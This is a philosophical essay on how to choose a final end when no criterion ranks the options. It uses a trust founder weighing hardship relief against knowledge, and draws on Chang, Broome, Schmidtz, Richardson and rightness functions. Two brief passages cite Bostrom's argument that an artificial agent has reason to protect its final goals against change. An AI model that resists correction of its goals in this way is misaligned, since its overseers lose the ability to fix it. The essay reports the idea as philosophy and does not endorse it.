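# Choosing a terminal goal when nothing ranks the candidates

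## What it means for no criterion to rank the candidates

A terminal goal, or final end, is something an agent pursues for its own sake. Most goals are instrumental, meaning people want them because of what they lead to. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* illustrates the difference with a man who wants to give his sister penicillin because he expects it to cure her pneumonia. If he expected it to kill her, he would fight just as hard to keep it from her. He wants her survival for its own sake. A change in factual beliefs can therefore remove the reason for an instrumental goal, and evidence can often settle an argument about one. A terminal goal doesn't get its value from a further goal, so someone choosing among several can't compare them by how well they serve a further purpose.

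Few people choose a terminal goal outright, but some come close. A person may have to decide what to live for, the founder of an institution may have to write its permanent charter, and the designer of an artificial agent has to give it some goal. The designer's choice may be hard to undo, because an agent has a reason to prevent changes to its final goals. Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that it is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later. His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so intelligence alone does not determine an agent's goal. This is a claim about which agents are possible. *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, states that the thesis is neither a claim about how things ought to be nor a form of moral relativism.

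A founder must write one permanent purpose for a trust. Her candidates, the terminal goals she must choose between, are to relieve hardship (H) and to advance knowledge (K). She compares them on two criteria, which are standards by which one candidate can count as better than another. Breadth of endorsement is how widely people would approve of the purpose, and durability is how long it is likely to remain worth pursuing. A higher score on either criterion is better.

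| Candidate | Breadth of endorsement | Durability |
|---|---|---|
| H (relieve hardship) | 10 | 2 |
| K (advance knowledge) | 4 | 9 |

Each criterion ranks the two purposes, in opposite directions. What the founder lacks is an accepted standard for which is better overall. (Adding up the scores would produce an answer, though only on assumptions about units and weights that need a defence of their own.)

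"Better overall" still has to mean better in some respect. According to Chang's *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (2013), nothing is better than anything else full stop, just as no stick is greater than another full stop. A comparison needs what she calls a covering consideration, such as length for sticks or, in the founder's case, goodness as a purpose for this trust. Her earlier *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) allows that this consideration may be no more than a list of everything relevant to the comparison. A comparison doesn't need a common unit either. Nobody can measure relieved hardship and new knowledge on one scale, but Chang warns against concluding that neither purpose can be better, since items without a shared unit may still be ranked.

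### Five situations

Suppose the founder thinks hard and concludes that nothing ranks H and K. Any of five situations could explain this conclusion, and what the founder should do depends on which one it is.

The simplest case is a tie. H and K are exactly equally good, so a slight improvement to either would make it the better one. The founder can toss a coin, which Chang accepts as a way to choose between equals (*Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*). She should still check for small differences, since even the smallest would settle the choice.

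H and K may instead be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. What the founder may then do depends on one's theory of justified choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (revised by Andersson and Hsieh, 2025) sets out the main theories. If a choice is justified only when the chosen option is at least as good as every alternative, the founder cannot justifiably choose either purpose. The economist Amartya Sen's more permissive rule, maximisation, requires only that the chosen option be no worse than any other, so she may choose either.

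Chang proposes parity as a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. Two items on a par are comparable, although neither is better and they are not equal. If parity is accepted, items are incomparable only when none of the four relations holds between them. Chang holds that a choice is rational only when some positive relation between the options supports it, and parity is such a relation. A founder whose candidates are on a par may therefore rationally choose either, but she could not choose rationally if they were incomparable. She would still be wrong to think of candidates on a par as equal, since a small improvement to one need not make it better than the other.

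Sometimes a ranking exists and the founder does not know it. Then it makes sense to keep looking. She can consult people, study how old trusts with similar purposes have fared, and delay signing if waiting would do little harm. If time runs out, she can choose the purpose that seems more likely to be the better one, and she would still be choosing for a reason, even if a weak one.

Or it may be neither true nor false that H is better, just as it may be neither true nor false that a man with thinning hair is bald. In that case more research would be wasted, because there is nothing to find. If the problem is that the word "better" is vague, the founder can choose a more precise meaning and decide by that. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson gives a different reason why a comparison might be neither true nor false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that a comparison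 of overall value has no truth value if it would serve no practical function. That might apply to a ranking of all works of art, but it hardly applies to the founder's comparison, because the founder has an obvious use for the answer.

### The small-improvement argument

These situations can feel alike to the person choosing, but what Chang named the "small-improvement argument" distinguishes a tie from the rest. It is also the main evidence philosophers offer that "better", "worse" and "equally good" do not cover every case. Leonard Savage hinted at a version about preferences in 1954, and R. Duncan Luce published one in 1958, crediting it to Howard Raiffa. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz later applied the argument to a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist.

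Let H+ be the same purpose as H in a slightly better draft, one likely to stay useful a little longer. The argument then runs:

1. H is not better than K, and K is not better than H.
2. H+ is better than H.
3. H+ is still not better than K.
4. If H and K were equally good, anything better than H would also be better than K. By step 2, H+ would be better than K, which contradicts step 3.
5. So H and K are not equally good, and by step 1 neither is better. None of the three usual relations holds between them.

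Step 2 is true because of how H+ was defined, and step 4 is true because of what "equally good" means. The argument therefore depends on steps 1 and 3, which are judgements about how relieving hardship compares with advancing knowledge. The founder can test whether she shares them by asking if one improved clause in the draft would settle the whole question in favour of H. If it would, her two purposes may well be tied. Most people who imagine themselves in her place will find that it would not. The argument's critics accept that people judge this way but doubt that the judgements are true.

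### Ignorance

The founder may have mistaken her own uncertainty for a fact about the purposes. Step 3 looks most convincing when the things being compared are very different, which also makes them hard to compare. K may in fact be better than H by a comfortable margin that she cannot see. In that case, H+ fails to beat K because K is still better, and step 1 is false.

Chang has three replies, of unequal strength. In the first, you taste a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea and judge that neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would taste better than the first cup of tea, but still not better than the coffee. It is hard to see what you could be ignorant of here, since you are the authority on how the drinks taste to you. The example is enough to show that sometimes none of the three relations holds. It does little for the founder, who is not an authority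 on which purpose is better for a trust, and Chang grants that a sceptic could accept the conclusion about the drinks and reject it in every other case.

Her second case is closer to the founder's. A philosophy department must decide which of two candidates for a chair, Aye and Bea, has shown more philosophical talent in her writings. The committee reads everything, discusses it thoroughly, collects opinions from around the world, and concludes that neither has shown more than the other. Chang argues that the members have positive evidence that neither is ahead, not just a lack of evidence, and that anyone who insists one of the usual relations must hold has to explain why careful people go wrong so regularly. The reply has some force, but a committee might return the same verdict if Aye led by less than it could detect, so the sceptic has the start of an explanation.

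The third reply doesn't depend on any particular verdict. If X and Y are two very different careers, raising the salary of X enough makes it better than Y, and cutting it enough makes it worse. The reply assumes only that a single dollar cannot turn X from worse than Y into better than Y. So if the salary rises a dollar at a time from the worse version to the better one, some version in between, X\*, must be neither better nor worse than Y. X\* cannot be exactly as good as Y either, because then fifty cents more would make it better than Y and fifty cents less would make it worse, and those two versions are only a dollar apart.

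This version doesn't require anyone to trust a verdict about a hard case, which makes it the best of the three answers to the charge of ignorance. But it looks suspiciously like a familiar puzzle. If adding one hair can never make a bald man not bald, then by adding hairs one at a time we can "prove" that a man with a full head of hair is bald. The puzzle arises because "bald" is vague, and "better" may be vague too.

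### Vagueness

In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, John Broome holds that these cases are entirely a matter of vagueness. He first compares a reddish orange with a range of colours running from pure red to bluish purple. Colours near the red end are definitely redder than the orange, colours near the purple end are definitely not, and for those in between the question has no definite answer. On the theory of vagueness Broome adopts, a vague word has a set of sharp senses, called sharpenings, and a sentence is definitely true only if it is true on every one of them. He then applies the same approach to Jean-Paul Sartre's student in occupied France, who could stay with his mother or try to join the Free French Forces in Britain. Broome holds the option of staying fixed and varies the prospects of leaving. Leaving is definitely better if the crossing is easy and the student has much to contribute,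 while staying is definitely better if the crossing will probably fail. The student's actual predicament lies somewhere between these cases.

If this is right, the small-improvement argument fails at step 1. Suppose some sharpenings of "better" put H above K and others put K above H, while every sharpening puts H+ above H. A slight improvement will usually be too small to put H+ above K on all the sharpenings that favour K, so H+ will not be definitely better than K. The founder's reluctance to let one clause decide the matter therefore makes sense. Yet one of the three usual relations holds on each sharpening, so it is not true on any of them that all three fail. She should have said that neither purpose is *definitely* better.

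That shows that vagueness could account for her judgements, but Broome wants to show that nothing else does. He once relied on what he calls the collapsing principle. Applied to value, it says that if X is definitely not better than Y, but it is not definite that Y is not better than X, then Y is definitely better than X. Y's higher standing is meant to be enough to make it better. If the principle held, no two things could be definitely unranked and definitely unequal. In *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle*, Elson derives a contradiction from it. In the version that Broome discusses, Elson is planning a holiday and prefers any large country to any that is not large, but does not otherwise care about size. China is definitely large, Ireland is definitely not, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is definitely not a better destination than France, but it is not definite that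 France is no better than Ireland. The principle therefore implies that France is definitely better than Ireland, and so definitely large. The same reasoning with China in Ireland's place implies that France is definitely not large.

Broome accepts that the principle is not true in every case, but he thinks the counterexample is contrived and the principle is plausible for common cases. He gives more weight to a point about gradation. As colours get closer to pure red, they seem to do steadily better in comparison with the orange. That progress would seem to stall if there were a middle zone where every colour was definitely neither more red than the orange, nor less red, nor equally red. He calls this evidence inconclusive too. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, doubts that the two phenomena exclude each other, and adds vagueness to a formal model of value that still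 allows several kinds of unranked pair.

Chang answers the vagueness view by arguing that stipulating an answer can resolve a borderline case of vagueness but not a hard comparison. Suppose Jack has to sort claims into true and false, and nothing depends on the result. Herbert is a borderline case of baldness, and Jack sorts "Herbert is bald" as true, though he could as well have tossed a coin. If Jill sorts it as false, she and Jack do not really disagree. But if they differ over the claim that Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo, they do disagree, and each can offer arguments. Tossing a coin would not settle the question. Chang calls what remains unresolved "resolutional remainder" and takes its presence to show that the case was never one of vagueness. She adds that this does not depend on high stakes. A teacher who stipulates that one child's finger painting is more beautiful than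 another's has not settled which is more beautiful, even though little depends on the answer.

A defender of vagueness can reply that evaluative words are special. People keep arguing over how to apply them in almost every case, so some argument will survive any stipulation, in borderline cases as in others. Chang responds that this would be a new kind of vagueness, which nobody has yet explained, and that if sharpening the word never settles the question, vagueness was not what made it hard. This response shifts the burden of explanation to the defender but does not refute the reply.

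If Broome is right, the founder can adopt one sharp sense of "better purpose" and apply it, and no question about merit will remain. Chang's view is that this stipulation would leave open which purpose is better, though a person who must decide at once may properly stipulate. The founder could then sign the charter on either view, but on Chang's she could not claim to have found the better purpose.

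### Parity

H and K may still be comparable even if none of the three relations holds between them and vagueness is not to blame. Derek Parfit, who used an example about two poets and a novelist competing for a prize, concluded that such rivals are imprecisely equal, and he thought the imprecision would remain even if we knew all the facts. Chang argues that parity is a distinct relation, using an example about Mozart and Michelangelo. They worked in such different arts that neither seems more creative, and they do not seem equally creative. Chang imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly worse in one respect than the one before, running from Michelangelo down to a hopeless sculptor named Talentlessi. Mozart is plainly more creative than Talentlessi, so the two are comparable. It is hard to believe that a small improvement in one respect could turn a sculptor who is comparable with Mozart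 into one who is not. If it never does, Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo.

The founder can build the same chain by imagining a version of the purpose K so weak that it would add almost nothing to anyone's knowledge. H is clearly better than that version. The founder then improves it in small steps until it is K again. If no single step can make it incomparable with H, then H and K are comparable.

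Chang admits that the chain works only where a gain in one respect can balance a loss in another. Suppose that two people's levels of well-being are (10, 9) in one state of affairs and (9, 10) in a second, and that nobody can weigh one person's well-being against the other's. The only rule left is that a state is better if someone is better off in it and no one is worse off. The two states are then incomparable. But if the first person's level in the second state rises from 9 to 10, that state becomes (10, 10), which is better than (10, 9). A small change has made the states comparable, which the chain assumed could not happen. So whether H and K are on a par or incomparable depends on whether durability can make up for a lack of endorsement, and the founder can't determine that from the scores alone.

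In *Parity and Comparability* (2016), Henrik Andersson raises the related worry that assuming small changes never produce incomparability may assume most of what Chang set out to prove. The objection seems fair against the general form of Chang's argument, and it leaves the founder with the same question about her own two criteria.

Whatever the right account, she could end up with a worse purpose through exchanges that each look permissible. Suppose the current draft of her charter contains H+. She exchanges it for K, since H+ is not better than K. Some weeks later she exchanges K for plain H, since K is not better than H either. She now has a worse purpose than the one she began with. Chang calls this normative leakage. It could not happen if H+ and K were equally good, because H would then be worse than K and the second exchange would be a plain mistake. A founder who believes that "better"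 is merely vague can protect herself by keeping to one sharpening throughout, since no single sharpening supports both exchanges. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Broome holds that people may change their minds and even end up worse off without being irrational, provided they repudiate the earlier choice. A person who would still endorse both choices at a single moment is puzzling.

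## Whether a final end can be chosen for a reason

The founder has assumed so far that there could be a reason to prefer one purpose to the other, even if she can't find it. Many philosophers and economists would reject that assumption. In their view, she can use reason to work out how to relieve hardship or advance knowledge, but not to choose which of the two to make her final end.

### The argument that reason selects only means

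Aristotle wrote in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that we deliberate not about ends but about ways and means. The modern view goes back to David Hume, who in 1739 called reason the slave of the passions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* recounts. On the usual reading, the passions supply the ends and reason works out how to reach them. Bertrand Russell wrote more bluntly in 1954 that reason has "nothing whatever to do with the choice of ends". David Schmidtz quotes Russell in *Choosing Ends* to disagree with him. Putnam (2004) writes in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays* that the same view once dominated economics, where Lionel Robbins held that "there is no room for argument" when values are in question.

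The argument for it is short:

1. To justify a choice is to show that it serves some end the chooser has.
2. A final end serves no further end.
3. So nobody can justify the choice of a final end.

This conclusion applies to easy choices as well as hard ones. If it is true, the founder could not justify choosing H even over a trust for counting the pebbles on one beach. Some theorists accept this for their own subject. Schmidtz cites Michael Resnik's statement that individual decision theory makes no moral or rational distinction between the goals of being a sadist and being a missionary.

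One way to resist the argument is to reject its first premise. People often accept it because the world that science describes seems to contain no objective values by which to judge ends. But "take the means to your ends" is itself a norm, and it is supposed to apply to people whether or not they care about it. Anyone who rejects all objective norms needs to explain why they keep this one, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the historical Hume may have rejected it too. It is also unclear where the reason to take the means comes from. If it doesn't matter whether the end is worth achieving, people could create reasons just by adopting ends they had no reason to adopt. Raz, in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, credits arguments of this kind with much of the recent interest in the subject.

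These objections make it hard to believe that means-end reasoning is enough, but they give the founder no way to assess H and K. The view also still has defenders, and in a 2021 abstract on PhilArchive, the philosopher Carlo DaVia explains why it persists. When critics point to another kind of reasoning, defenders reply either that it isn't really practical or that it is a series of means-end steps under another description. Schmidtz's reply avoids this stalemate because he uses only means-end reasoning.

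### Choosing an end and pursuing it

Schmidtz starts with someone who wants to go for a two-mile run. The run may be a final end for her, or an instrumental one if she runs to be healthy. If she wants some aerobic exercise, the run is a constitutive end, because running two miles is itself exercise rather than a cause of it. The same run can be more than one of these at once.

He adds a fourth kind to these, the *maieutic* end, which a person achieves by coming to have other ends. (The word refers to midwifery and has long described the way Socrates drew knowledge out of his students.) As a teenager, Kate doesn't know what she wants to do with her life, but she knows she wants a career and the goals that come with one. Eventually she settles on surgery, goes to medical school, and pursues surgery as an end in itself. Settling on a career was her maieutic end, and she achieved it by choosing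 a final end.

Schmidtz argues that Kate can choose surgery in order to have a career without surgery being only a means, because her reason for *choosing* an end can differ from her reason for *pursuing* it. He himself, for example, writes partly because he loves writing. Becoming so devoted to it also helped him get a university job, and he may have known that it would when he began to cultivate the taste. If the job were still his only reason to write, he would have no wish to write after retiring, which he finds hard to believe.

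The distinction exposes a gap in the argument. Premise 2 is true of pursuit, since by definition people pursue a final end for its own sake. But the conclusion is about choice, and choosing a final end may serve other ends. To close the gap, a defender would have to add that nobody can choose an end for one reason and pursue it for another. That claim about human psychology seems false.

The two reasons can differ because adopting an end often changes a person's attitude to it. Schmidtz imagines a student who feels ambivalent about every subject she might major in. If she expects that she would come to see philosophy as good in itself, that expectation can be her reason for choosing it now, before she sees it that way. The example answers a more careful critic, who might say that choosing something *as a final end* already means regarding it as good in itself, so the two reasons must be the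 same.

If Kate had wanted to be a surgeon only for the prestige, losing her desire for prestige would remove her reason to continue. Her maieutic end of finding a career also disappears, but because she has achieved it, and her reasons for practising surgery remain. She may still value having a career, though she no longer has to look for one.

This answer is less convincing for the general end of finding things to live for, which a person may never fully achieve. Kate may pursue everything for the sake of that end. Schmidtz replies with the example of her husband's death. If she had been devoted to him only as a way of having someone to live for, she would be ready to replace him. She isn't, because she had become devoted to him in particular. The example is persuasive about marriages, and it seems fair to extend it to any end that people can come to value for its own sake.

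### Unchosen ends and the top of the chain

People don't choose all their ends. Most people simply find that they want to survive and to be good at what they do. They don't need a reason to have ends like these, only a reason to reject them, which Schmidtz calls the ends' normative inertia. Because these ends tend to stay in place, a person can use them to judge other ends she might adopt. For example, Kate loves playing jazz guitar, but her friends find her playing intolerable, so her unchosen wish to be competent counts against making it her career.

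Harry Frankfurt holds that a person can ask what her final ends should be only if some of what she cares about is already fixed. Schmidtz accepts a version of this but denies that the fixed part must be permanent. He points out that childhood is the foundation for adulthood, yet people outgrow it. Some of what is fixed at one time, such as a person's character, also results from her earlier choices.

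If every choice of ends relies on ends already in place, there may always be one at the top that nothing justifies. Bernard Williams thought there had to be. Schmidtz responds with three formal models of how a person's ends can support one another. In all of them, she pursues instrumental and constitutive ends as means to a final end F. *Choosing* F is a means to a particular maieutic end m, such as settling on a career. Achieving m is part of achieving the overarching maieutic end M, finding something to live for. The models differ in what comes above M.

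| Model | Order of justification | What remains unjustified |
|---|---|---|
| First | choosing F → m → M | M |
| Second | choosing F → m → M → survival | survival |
| Third | choosing F → m → M → survival → pursuing F | nothing |

The first model explains how someone could rationally choose most of her final ends, though it takes M for granted. In the second, she has a reason to find things to live for, because people who have them are more determined to stay alive. This makes survival the topmost end. Schmidtz does not stop there, because biology explains why people want to survive but doesn't show that they have reason to. He adds that the will to survive varies in strength and will decay unless survival is for something.

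So in the third model survival becomes a means to pursuing the final ends the person has acquired. The chain is now a circle, but Schmidtz thinks this is harmless. Each link is an empirical claim that could turn out to be false, and once every link has a justification, he sees nothing further to justify. The circle also takes time to complete, because a person begins with a bare wish to survive and only later has reasons for it. The wish is therefore more like a launching pad than a foundation. Schmidtz allows that a desire for happiness or a dread of boredom could start the process equally well.

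The third model relies on circular justification, which not everyone will accept. But the main reply to the argument doesn't depend on that model, because the first model is enough to show that a person can choose a final end for a reason.

### A reason for some end, or for this one

Kate's maieutic end of settling on a career gives her a reason to choose one but, as Schmidtz acknowledges, no reason to choose surgery in particular, because any career would fully satisfy that end. The founder faces the same difficulty, because signing either charter would give her trust a purpose.

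Schmidtz uses the overarching end to compare the candidates. People achieve that end by degrees, so Kate can ask how much each career would give her to live for. He thinks it helps if a pursuit feels important, though the most important cause isn't always the best choice. Coaching children's football may give a person more to live for than trying to end world hunger, if the larger task only overwhelms her. It also helps if the pursuit is hard enough, as nobody would enjoy building model ships that took a moment to assemble. Some ends damage the ability to care about anything. Someone who makes being high on drugs his end becomes less able to pursue goals and less committed to them. Schmidtz compares these considerations to the advice to buy low and sell high, which describes success without giving a procedure for achieving it.

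They can favour H over K if the founder is deciding how to spend her own life. If she is a gifted organiser and a poor scientist, relieving hardship will probably give her more to live for. But she is writing a purpose for a trust that will outlive her, and the purpose that suits her best need not be the better one for the trust. She could ask instead which purpose would keep future trustees devoted to their work. This is relevant, but it is close to durability, which she has already scored, and she would still have to weigh it against how widely people would endorse the purpose.

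Schmidtz also claims only that the choice of a final end can be rational, not that the end itself can be. A cruel cause might give its followers a great deal to live for. The circular model does not help assess the ends either, because someone devoted to hardship could complete a circle just as someone devoted to knowledge could.

When none of Kate's options stands out, Schmidtz says she should eventually pick one and hope to grow into it. He compares her to a man who needs a car when no car on offer is clearly the best. At some point, buying one of them is clearly better than going without. This is sensible advice, but it only gives Kate a reason to stop hesitating, which would support K exactly as well as H.

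### Making a vague end more specific

Other philosophers question whether deliberation starts from finished ends. The title of Aurel Kolnai's essay *Deliberation Is of Ends* reverses Aristotle's remark. In *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, David Wiggins (1980) argues that Aristotle never meant to confine deliberation to means in the narrow sense. He reads Aristotle's phrase "toward the end" as covering both means, such as a cloak for keeping warm, and constituents of an end, which are things it is already part of the end to have. On this reading, someone deliberating about what is "toward" a good life may be working out what a good life consists of.

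Schmidtz is not persuaded, because a man who is still considering a maroon tie may have no doubts about the suit it would go with. That seems right when the end is already clear, as it is with a suit. Elijah Millgram (2008), in *Specificationism*, describes a case in which the end itself was unclear. In the 1970s and 1980s, French government bodies and the company Matra Transport invested about half a billion francs in Aramis, a guided transport system that was to carry each passenger from door to door, or nearly so, without changes or intermediate stops. But nobody could order parts until the designers had decided what they wanted. The founder's phrase "relieve hardship" is similarly unclear, since it doesn't settle whether loneliness counts, or whether preventing a famine counts for as much as feeding its victims.

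In *Specifying ends*, a chapter of *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends*, Henry Richardson (1994) defines specification as a relation between two ends or norms. Specifying an end differs from finding a means to it and from deducing a conclusion from a rule. Deduction would require the first end to apply strictly to every possible act, and Richardson denies that the ends people start with have this form. The founder can therefore replace "relieve hardship" with "relieve hardship by finding and removing its causes", even though the first does not entail the second.

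But if the general end doesn't entail any one specification, the choice among them looks arbitrary. Richardson responds to this objection in his dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends* (1986). Drawing on Aristotle's account of practical wisdom, he argues that a person should specify an end so that it fits best with all her other ends. Experience helps by training her to notice which of those ends a situation affects. He extends the method to final ends.

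Henry Sidgwick, the nineteenth-century utilitarian, would not have accepted this, because he held that reason can resolve a conflict between two considerations only by appeal to a third that is more general and more firmly supported. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning*, Richardson replies that a person can also "prune and adjust" her beliefs until they support one another. The more general belief is not always the firmer one. The founder may be surer that her trust should not ignore a famine next door than of any general theory of what trusts are for, and she may revise the theory to fit.

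Richardson's method can help the founder choose among the goals in her table. Suppose a new purpose, finding and removing the causes of hardship, would score 8 for breadth of endorsement and 9 for durability. K scores 4 and 9, so the new purpose is equally durable and more widely endorsed, and K drops out if nothing else matters. H is still in contention because its breadth score is 10, but the founder now has to compare two ways of relieving hardship, which may be easier than comparing hardship with knowledge. These scores are hypothetical, and a redraft might just as well produce a compromise that few people endorse and that soon goes out of date.

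The answer to the charge of arbitrariness therefore only partly succeeds. Fit rules out many specifications, but two may fit equally well, and Richardson has no principle for choosing between them, so he leaves the decision to the deliberator. Eugene Garver, in *Practical Reasoning About Final Ends*, a review of Richardson's book, quotes his remark that "the sovereign deliberator" declares closure, rather than some ultimate principle. Garver adds that some people may not welcome this. Ends supported by reason remain open to revision, and they may think it safer to accept their ends without argument. Someone writing a permanent charter might well share that fear.

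Fit also depends on what the person already cares about. Two founders, one who has spent her life among scientists and one who grew up poor, could reason equally well and still specify their purposes differently. The fewer ends someone starts with, the less there is for a new one to fit.

### Why a goal nearly always ranks itself first

An agent that already has a terminal goal can use that goal as its criterion. This seems to avoid all these difficulties, but it makes the answer predictable.

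Suppose the founder cares only about relieving hardship and has money for 100 projects. Under a charter for H, all 100 would relieve hardship. Under a charter for K, all 100 would produce knowledge, and perhaps 20 would also relieve hardship. She compares 100 with 20 and chooses H. A second founder cares only about knowledge. If 10 of the projects under H would also produce some knowledge, she compares 100 with 10 and chooses K. Neither has made a mistake, and they may agree on all the facts. Each founder chooses the goal she already holds, so her choice is no evidence that it is the better goal.

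People can suffer from a milder version of this. Schmidtz describes a chess grandmaster who finds chess supremely important, partly because he is losing the ability to find anything else important. His choices have made him into someone whom those choices satisfy. Schmidtz thinks an observer can still criticise the choices if there is reason to believe the grandmaster has less to live for than he could have had, but the observer is then using a standard that does not come from chess. Most people have several ends and can use one to criticise another, as when someone gives up leisure for a career, but an agent with a single terminal goal cannot do this.

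Some goals are exceptions to the rule that a goal comes first when judged by its own standard. A person who aims only at happiness may achieve little of it, since people tend to become happy by pursuing other things for their own sake. Her goal therefore gives her a reason to adopt different ones. The bare wish to survive works in a similar way in Schmidtz's models. Another exception would be an agent whose only goal was to have some other goal. Kate's maieutic end is a little like that, which is why it could lead her to a new final end. Most goals are not like this, and an agent will usually see a replacement as a loss, which is why, as Bostrom argued, it has a reason to protect the goal it has.

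The problem of selection is therefore hardest for an agent whose final goal is not yet settled, because it has no settled goal by which to decide between H and K. If Frankfurt is right, the agent must already care about something before it can choose, but what it cares about may be too general to rank the candidates, as Kate's wish for a career was.

A designer, by contrast, already has ends and can ask which goal for the agent would serve them best. Sometimes that will settle the choice. When it doesn't, asking the agent won't help, because it has nothing to judge by until she gives it a goal, and afterwards it will probably approve of whichever goal she gave it.

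## Rightness functions: from a theory to a set of permitted goals

If the founder's own ends do not settle the choice between H and K, she might turn to a moral theory. Some theories only rank outcomes or actions as better or worse. But she has to act, so she needs a theory that specifies which purposes she may write into the charter.

*What Matters and How it Matters* (Dietrich and List 2017) uses a *rightness function* to describe what such a theory permits. Let C be a choice context, a situation in which an agent has to choose, and let [C] be the set of options available in it. A rightness function R assigns to each context C a subset R(C) of [C], which contains the permissible options. An option can be an action, a policy or a plan, so adopting a terminal goal can be an option too. The theory then permits or forbids adopting the goal, rather than the goal itself. It might count knowledge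 as a fine thing to live for and still forbid the founder to bind future trustees to it.

For the founder, [C] is {H, K}, so R(C) can take four values. If it has one member, the theory requires that purpose. For example, a theory on which resources must go first to the worst off might give {H}. If R(C) is {H, K}, she may choose either. If it is empty, she faces a moral dilemma, because whatever she chooses is wrong. *Consequentialize This* (Brown 2011) traces dilemmas of this kind to theories with absolute prohibitions, which can rule out every option. A theory that forbade binding people to a purpose they never agreed to would rule out both charters. But the founder should check that [C] includes all her options before concluding that she faces a dilemma. If she could also leave the trust unfounded, that option belongs in [C], and the theory may permit it.

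Two permissible options need not be equally good. Some theories treat certain options as saintly or heroic, and so better than duty requires. Others require only an option that is good enough. Brown invents a "satisficing" utilitarianism that permits any option whose total well-being is at least 0.8 times that of every alternative. If the totals are 120, 100 and 80, the cut-off is 96, so the theory permits the options with totals of 120 and 100, although the first is better. A founder who accepts a theory like this may have a good reason to prefer one permissible purpose, even though she has no duty to choose it.

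### When a ranking can explain the permissions

One might expect a ranking to lie behind every rightness function, with the permissible options at the top. Dietrich and List call R *representable* by a relation ≽, read as "beats or ties with", if in every context

R(C) = {x in [C] : x ≽ y for every y in [C]}.

The same relation has to work in every context, and some reasonable rightness functions fail this test. Dietrich and List take their example from Sen's *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993). A guest at a dinner party may take any piece of cake except the biggest, because that would be greedy. When there is a big piece x, a medium piece y and a small piece z, the permitted set is {y, z}. Without x, y is the biggest piece, and the permitted set is {z}.

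No relation can produce both results. Since y is permissible among the three pieces, it must beat or tie with both of the others, including z. But then y would also be permissible when only y and z are left, and it isn't.

A defender of rankings may reply that this description of the options leaves out too much. Taking the medium piece is modest when a bigger one remains and greedy when it is the biggest, so these are two different acts, and a ranking can put them in different places. The reply has some merit, since the other guests would see a difference. But if every option's description includes the whole context, no option ever occurs twice, and a ranking can reproduce any permissions. Dietrich and List object that such a ranking only restates the permissions in another notation. They prefer to leave the options as they are and treat politeness as a property that an option has only in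 relation to the others on offer.

The founder could have a similar scruple. Suppose she thinks it presumptuous to choose the grandest purpose on her list, and she considers H grander than K. If the list is {H, K}, she may choose only K. If someone adds an even grander purpose G, "improve the condition of humanity", she may choose H as well. An adviser who favoured H could therefore make it permissible by proposing a purpose that nobody would choose.

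This sensitivity makes sense at a dinner party, where the guests can see what you left for them. It is harder to defend in a permanent charter, because the trust's beneficiaries will not care which purposes the founder turned down. That does not prove her inconsistent, since Sen argues that we can judge whether a pattern of choices is consistent only by referring to something outside it, such as objectives, values or norms. But the founder should at least be able to name the norm that makes G relevant to the choice between H and K.

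### One incomplete ranking, two rightness functions

Even when a ranking does lie behind the permissions, it may be incomplete, and then it does not determine them by itself. Take the founder's judgements about H, K and H+, the slightly better draft of H. She ranks H+ above H and does not rank K against either of them. Call a candidate *best* if it is at least as good as every available rival, and *maximal* if no available rival is better. Every best candidate is maximal. When the ranking is complete the reverse holds too, which may be why, as *Reason and Justice* notes, writing on reasoned ethics often overlooks the distinction. The founder's ranking is incomplete, and the two rules come apart:

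| Available candidates | Permitted if only the best will do | Permitted if any maximal candidate will do |
|---|---|---|
| H, K | none | H, K |
| H+, H | H+ | H+ |
| H+, K | none | H+, K |
| H+, H, K | none | H+, K |

The founder's judgements are the same in both columns, but the best-only rule puts her in a dilemma whenever K is on the list. The maximal rule permits at least one purpose as long as the list is finite and the ranking has no cycles. An example of a cycle is ranking H above K, K above a third purpose, and that purpose above H.

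In the right-hand column, K is permissible and H is not when all three candidates are available, but H is permissible when the choice is between H and K alone. This violates a condition Brown calls Dominance, which says that if x is right and y wrong in one situation, y cannot be right in any situation where x is available. He proves that permissions come from maximising a single complete ranking only if they satisfy Dominance, never produce a dilemma, and are the same for every agent. So no complete ranking can explain why H and K are both permissible when they are the only candidates, while adding H+ rules out H but not K. Her incomplete ranking can, because it places H+ above H but not above K.

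Dietrich and List also consider a rule that permits whichever options beat or tie with the largest number of available options, counting themselves. This rule never produces a dilemma, even in a cycle. But applied to H+, H and K, it gives H+ a count of two and the others one each, so only H+ is permissible. Without H, H+ and K would have one each and both would be permissible. K becomes impermissible only because H, an inferior version of H+, is also available, which is a poor reason to reject a terminal goal.

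### Best or merely unbeaten

Brown argues for the maximal rule with a story about sightseeing. He has promised to show you one of the most impressive sights in Britain, second to none, and takes you to Salisbury Cathedral. If you later learn of a more impressive sight, you can complain. But suppose you learn only that Salisbury and Stonehenge are unranked, so Salisbury is not *at least as* impressive as Stonehenge. Brown thinks you then have no complaint, because he could answer that Stonehenge isn't more impressive. An unbeaten option therefore counts as one of the best, and a theory that tells people to do what is best should permit it.

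That clarifies how to use the phrase "one of the best" more than it clarifies what the founder may do. Sen (1997) makes a more practical argument in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*. People may have to choose even if they have not finished judging, and "only an ass will wait for optimization". Sen's example is Buridan's ass, the donkey that starved between two haystacks. On his interpretation, the donkey could not rank the haystacks, so neither was best, but both were maximal and either was better than starving.

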